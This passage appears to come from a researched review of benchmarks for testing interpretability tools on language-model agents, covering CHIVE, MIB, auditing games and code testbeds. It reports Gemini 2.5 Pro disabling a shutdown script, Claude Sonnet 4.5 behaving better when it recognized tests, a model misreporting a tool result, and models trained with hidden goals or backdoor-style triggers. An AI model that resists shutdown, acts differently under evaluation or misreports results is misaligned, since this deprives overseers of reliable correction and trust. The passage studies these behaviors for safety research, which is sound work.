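| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B, whether its written reasoning was on or off.

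The predictors might have used good tools badly. To test this, the researchers varied the number of tool calls and the number of token positions per call, but no setting changed Opus's AUC by more than 0.012. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, so that it couldn't pick the wrong tokens. None of these changes improved the predictions.

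The readings added little to what the transcript already showed. Among 479 claims in which the edit did change the behavior, the researchers found only three with NLA descriptions stating that the edited feature caused it. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by only 0.001.

The predictors were still partly responsible. Gemini could have ignored the NLA's descriptions, which barely affected the other two predictors. The descriptions also made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. This lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. In an earlier run of the Twitch case, the NLA described famous streamers, and Opus concluded that changing the default value would have no effect.

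Overall, the result counts against the tools, at least for this purpose. This is to be expected from the ladder that Joshi and colleagues describe, since reading an internal state reveals a correlation and the claims concern the effect of a change. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only reading, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would simply run the experiment, and one that could use steering or activation patching could approximate it. The result therefore doesn't apply to activation patching, on which much of the research on factual recall depends. The researchers add that finding causes may require access to the model's weights or circuits, which none of the three tools provides.

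Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, considers the test fair but not the best case for interpretability. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the work, he argues that the tools are most useful where behavioral tests are hard to run. For example, a model might refrain from causing serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested, without saying so. Checking this by editing the prompt would require a scenario realistic enough to fool the model, which is difficult to build. This defense is reasonable, but the tools' answers are also hard to check in such cases.

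The result also affects how to read Anthropic's system cards, which often use these tools. In a blog post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive, and separating what the tools revealed from what a reader could learn from the transcript. In the paper, they gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 a description of a model that misreports a tool's result, the failure that Anthropic also studied with an attribution graph. In all ten attempts, each model's first guess was that the misreporting model had already calculated the answer itself. The researchers knew the cause when they wrote the description, which may have made it easier to guess, and a correct guess doesn't test the explanation. But the exercise suggests that, for this failure, internal evidence is more useful for confirming an explanation than for thinking of one.

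CHIVE's data can also be used to train models. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behavior, and the trained models did about as well as Opus reading the same transcripts. However, when two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same data, each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own, so the models showed no sign of using private knowledge of their own internal states. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to produce 4,520 training questions about a newer Qwen model.

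CHIVE includes few of the difficulties that agents pose. The WildChat prompts are at most 8,000 characters long and the answers at most 500 tokens in the main experiments, far shorter than the coding runs that Silva and colleagues studied. A failure that occurs in one run out of ten is too rare to be included. Some of the data for the training experiments came from multi-turn conversations with simulated tools, but CHIVE treats each of the model's turns as a separate case and resamples only that turn. It can be used to find the cause of one bad response, but not to trace how a mistake affects later steps.

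### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Another way to get known answers is to keep the behavior simple and compare methods for finding its causes inside the model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose, around four main tasks:

- completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary";
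- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits;
- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's color, which the prompt states;
- answering multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level, with an easy and a hard set.

The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt has fixed variants that differ from it in a chosen way, such as the position of the right answer.

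In one track, a method has to find the circuit behind the behavior. The benchmark keeps the circuit running on the original prompt and replaces everything outside it with states from the partner prompt. It then calculates how faithful the circuit C is to the whole network N:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the right answer to the prompt minus the logit of the right answer to its partner, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. The circuit has the same m as the whole network when f is 1, and the same m as ∅ when f is 0.

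Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so the benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. The first score, CPR, is the area under the resulting curve and rewards methods that find components that help the model answer correctly. The second score, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so its best possible value is zero. It also takes account of components that work against the correct answer.

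One of the best methods is a fast approximation to activation patching. On Llama 3.1 8B, its CMD was 0.01 on the sentence about Mary and John and 0.00 on arithmetic, but 0.11 on the easy science questions and 0.22 on the hard ones. Randomly chosen circuits had a CMD of about 0.74. So methods that work almost perfectly on the most-studied tasks do less well on more realistic questions, even though the answer is still a single letter.

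In the other track, a method has to find where the model represents a particular variable. For 17 + 25, one such variable might be the 1 that a person carries to the tens column. If the method has found it, replacing its value with the 0 from 30 + 47, where nothing carries over, should change the answer from 42 to 32. No method the researchers tried produced the expected result in more than 65% of cases. The same track includes factual recall, with prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of". The best method changed a city's continent without disturbing its other attributes in up to 85% of cases, but its country in at most 67%. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than individual dimensions of the model's internal state.

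The benchmark has led to better methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that participants improved circuit-finding by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. Methods that allowed nonlinear representations did substantially better at locating variables.

But the design does not accommodate agents, because it pairs every prompt with a fixed second prompt and requires a short answer that can be scored simply. It also mostly studies cases where the model succeeds. Mueller and colleagues argue that a model should generally be able to do a task before its mechanism is worth analyzing, and in the track on variables they remove every example that the model gets wrong. They mention explaining wrong answers as a possible extension.

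### What a benchmark for agents would need

Aghzal and colleagues write that no interpretability benchmark for agents exists. They list what one would have to specify in addition to a task and a model:

- an environment in which the agent acts;
- a distribution of trajectories, so that researchers know which runs a result applies to;
- a known trajectory-level failure;
- a known trigger for that failure.

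The benchmark would also have to define what counts as a correct explanation, and test whether a proposed explanation is faithful to the model, complete, and useful for fixing the problem. The paper's own study of the web agent had no known trigger.

Each existing testbed meets some of these requirements. The table includes Traverse, the collection in which people marked the first mistake in an agent's run.

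| Testbed | Environment | Trajectories | Known failure | Known trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | None | None | None in the track on variables | The difference between paired prompts |
| CHIVE | None for most prompts | Single responses | Unexpected behavior | An edit that changes the behavior |
| Traverse | Recorded runs only | Whole runs | First mistake, marked by people | None |
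| Web-agent study | Live websites | Up to ten steps | Action missing from the list | None |

Combining two of these approaches could fill some of the gaps. Researchers could take a run in which people have marked the first mistake, restore the environment to the step before it, edit what the agent had seen and let the agent continue from there many times. This would extend CHIVE's experiments to whole runs, but it would be expensive and wouldn't work on live websites, which can't be reset.

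Researchers could also build the trigger into the environment, as Anthropic did with the tool that returned 492 instead of 491. They would then know when the trigger appeared and could measure how often the agent fails without it. This would establish which input causes the failure, but that is only part of the ground truth the benchmark needs. A proposed circuit would still need its own test, such as whether changing it makes the agent respond as if the trigger were absent.

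### Models trained to misbehave

A more common way to create a known failure is to train it into the model. In an auditing game, one group fine-tunes a model to have a hidden goal or keep a secret, and other people or agents try to discover it. The tools that failed on CHIVE had helped in such games.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the training. In one game, a model is fine-tuned on a secret word that it must not reveal. One successful way to find the word is to check which concepts are active just before the model replies and look for one that appears nowhere in the conversation. This works because the word comes from the fine-tuning. In CHIVE, the cause of the behavior is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter called `max`, so it does not stand out.

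Minder, Dumas and colleagues had already warned about this in October 2025, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and found that the difference in internal states revealed the subject even when the models processed unrelated text. Steering a model with that difference made it produce text resembling its fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. Success on a fine-tuned model may therefore show that a tool can detect recent, narrow training, which is much easier than explaining behavior the model acquired in the usual way.

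This creates a trade-off for agent benchmarks. Fine-tuning can supply a known failure and a known trigger. For example, researchers could train an agent to delete files whenever a certain company's name appears. But a tool might then identify the company from the trace left by fine-tuning without revealing anything about how the agent decides what to do over a long run. Mixed training data should help, as would a comparison with a tool that reads internal states only on unrelated text, since that tool could find the trace but not the decision.

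### Tests tied to a practical goal

Some researchers would rather judge interpretability by whether it solves a problem than by whether it recovers the true mechanism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes its move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed by progress toward that goal and found that most existing techniques work poorly on agents and long written reasoning.

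It recommends choosing a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then a proxy task on current models where success should make researchers more confident that they are getting closer to that goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including those that don't use internal states. One of its example tasks is to predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behavior, which is close to what CHIVE later tested.

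Its main example concerns tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's tests had fallen to zero, partly because it recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers steered it away from representing the situation as a test, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognizes tests. However, steering might have caused some of the misbehavior directly, if the steering direction also contained concepts related to misbehavior. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check.

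Its own investigation of an agent did not examine the model's internal states. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a command-line environment when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like an attempt to preserve itself, but its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied.

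This successfully explains an agent's failure, with a cause confirmed by experiment. The new instruction solved the problem, but the proxy task didn't show how Gemini weighs two conflicting instructions, so the result gives little reason to expect the same mechanism in another agent. Proxy tasks are best suited to testing whether a detector or correction keeps working in a new setting. They are less informative about whether the agent uses the same components, or even the same kind of mechanism, as a model answering a short question.

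The team acknowledges that researchers can also optimize for the proxy at the expense of the goal. A lie detector that recognizes only explicit statements of an intention to lie could do very well on a test but miss strategic deception. A commenter on the post objects that scientists often can't foresee what a discovery will be good for, and that asking Newton for a practical application in advance might have discouraged his work. Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should pursue basic questions but thinks that too many already do.

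### Code as a testbed

Martian, a company that works on interpretability, is offering a $1 million prize for research in the field, with a focus on models that write code. It gives two main reasons for this focus. Programs have precisely defined behavior, so researchers can run them, inspect each intermediate state and often determine whether the result is correct. Coding is also already a major use of language models, including agents that call tools and work over many steps.

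The company wants studies of realistic work, such as debugging with tools and changes that affect several files or a whole project. In benchmarks, it wants interpretability methods to beat simple alternatives such as prompting, fine-tuning and linear probes, since beating another weak interpretability method proves little. Researchers should also check that an intervention doesn't break what already worked, as steering sometimes did in Li and Li's experiments.

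Code makes it easier to label an agent's failures than their causes. A test can establish that an edit broke the program, and an execution trace can identify the faulty line, but neither explains why the agent wrote that line. The agent might have misread a file, remembered an outdated version of a library or misunderstood the task 20 steps earlier. To label causes, a benchmark based on code would still need planted triggers, or repeated runs from the same step with different inputs.

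### The case for small and narrow tasks

Martian also wants benchmarks with a known or controllable mechanism. Existing ones mostly involve small models or artificial tasks. Without such benchmarks, researchers could take a long time to notice that a method produces convincing but false explanations.

Researchers trained the fifth model in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to implement a known circuit, so they could check which connections each method found. Full activation patching, which measures the effect of every connection separately, had an AUC of 0.28, below the 0.44 for random choices. A faster approximation scored 0.81. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the full method because it is slow, which may explain part of its poor result. They also point out that the effects of removing connections one at a time can be a misleading guide to the effect of removing several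 together. The full method's poor performance would have been much harder to detect on an agent, where nobody knows the right circuit.

OpenAI has tried to make narrow tasks more informative by changing the model. Its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes models in which each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple algorithmic tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while preserving the behavior, which left a small circuit to examine. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 reply to the pragmatic approach, cites this work as evidence that the field is still making progress toward a full understanding of neural networks. Gao argues that this understanding would make it much easier to explain a model's unexpected behavior.

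However, small test models are far from the scale of agents. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, presents models with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases for understanding networks completely. The largest that the center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, while the web agent had about 7 billion. Tests on small models can show that a method is wrong, but a method that works on them may still fail on an agent for reasons unrelated to whether it finds true causes.

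A result can also fail even after a small change to the prompt, as when a circuit stops working because the prompt uses letters instead of names. MechEvalAgent, a system from February 2026, checks whether the results of interpretability research reproduce and generalize. Such checks could remove unreliable findings before anyone tries them on an agent. Aghzal and colleagues would like to know whether a circuit for planning in a web agent has an equivalent in a coding agent or a robot. Researchers would first need such a circuit in one agent and comparable tests in the others.
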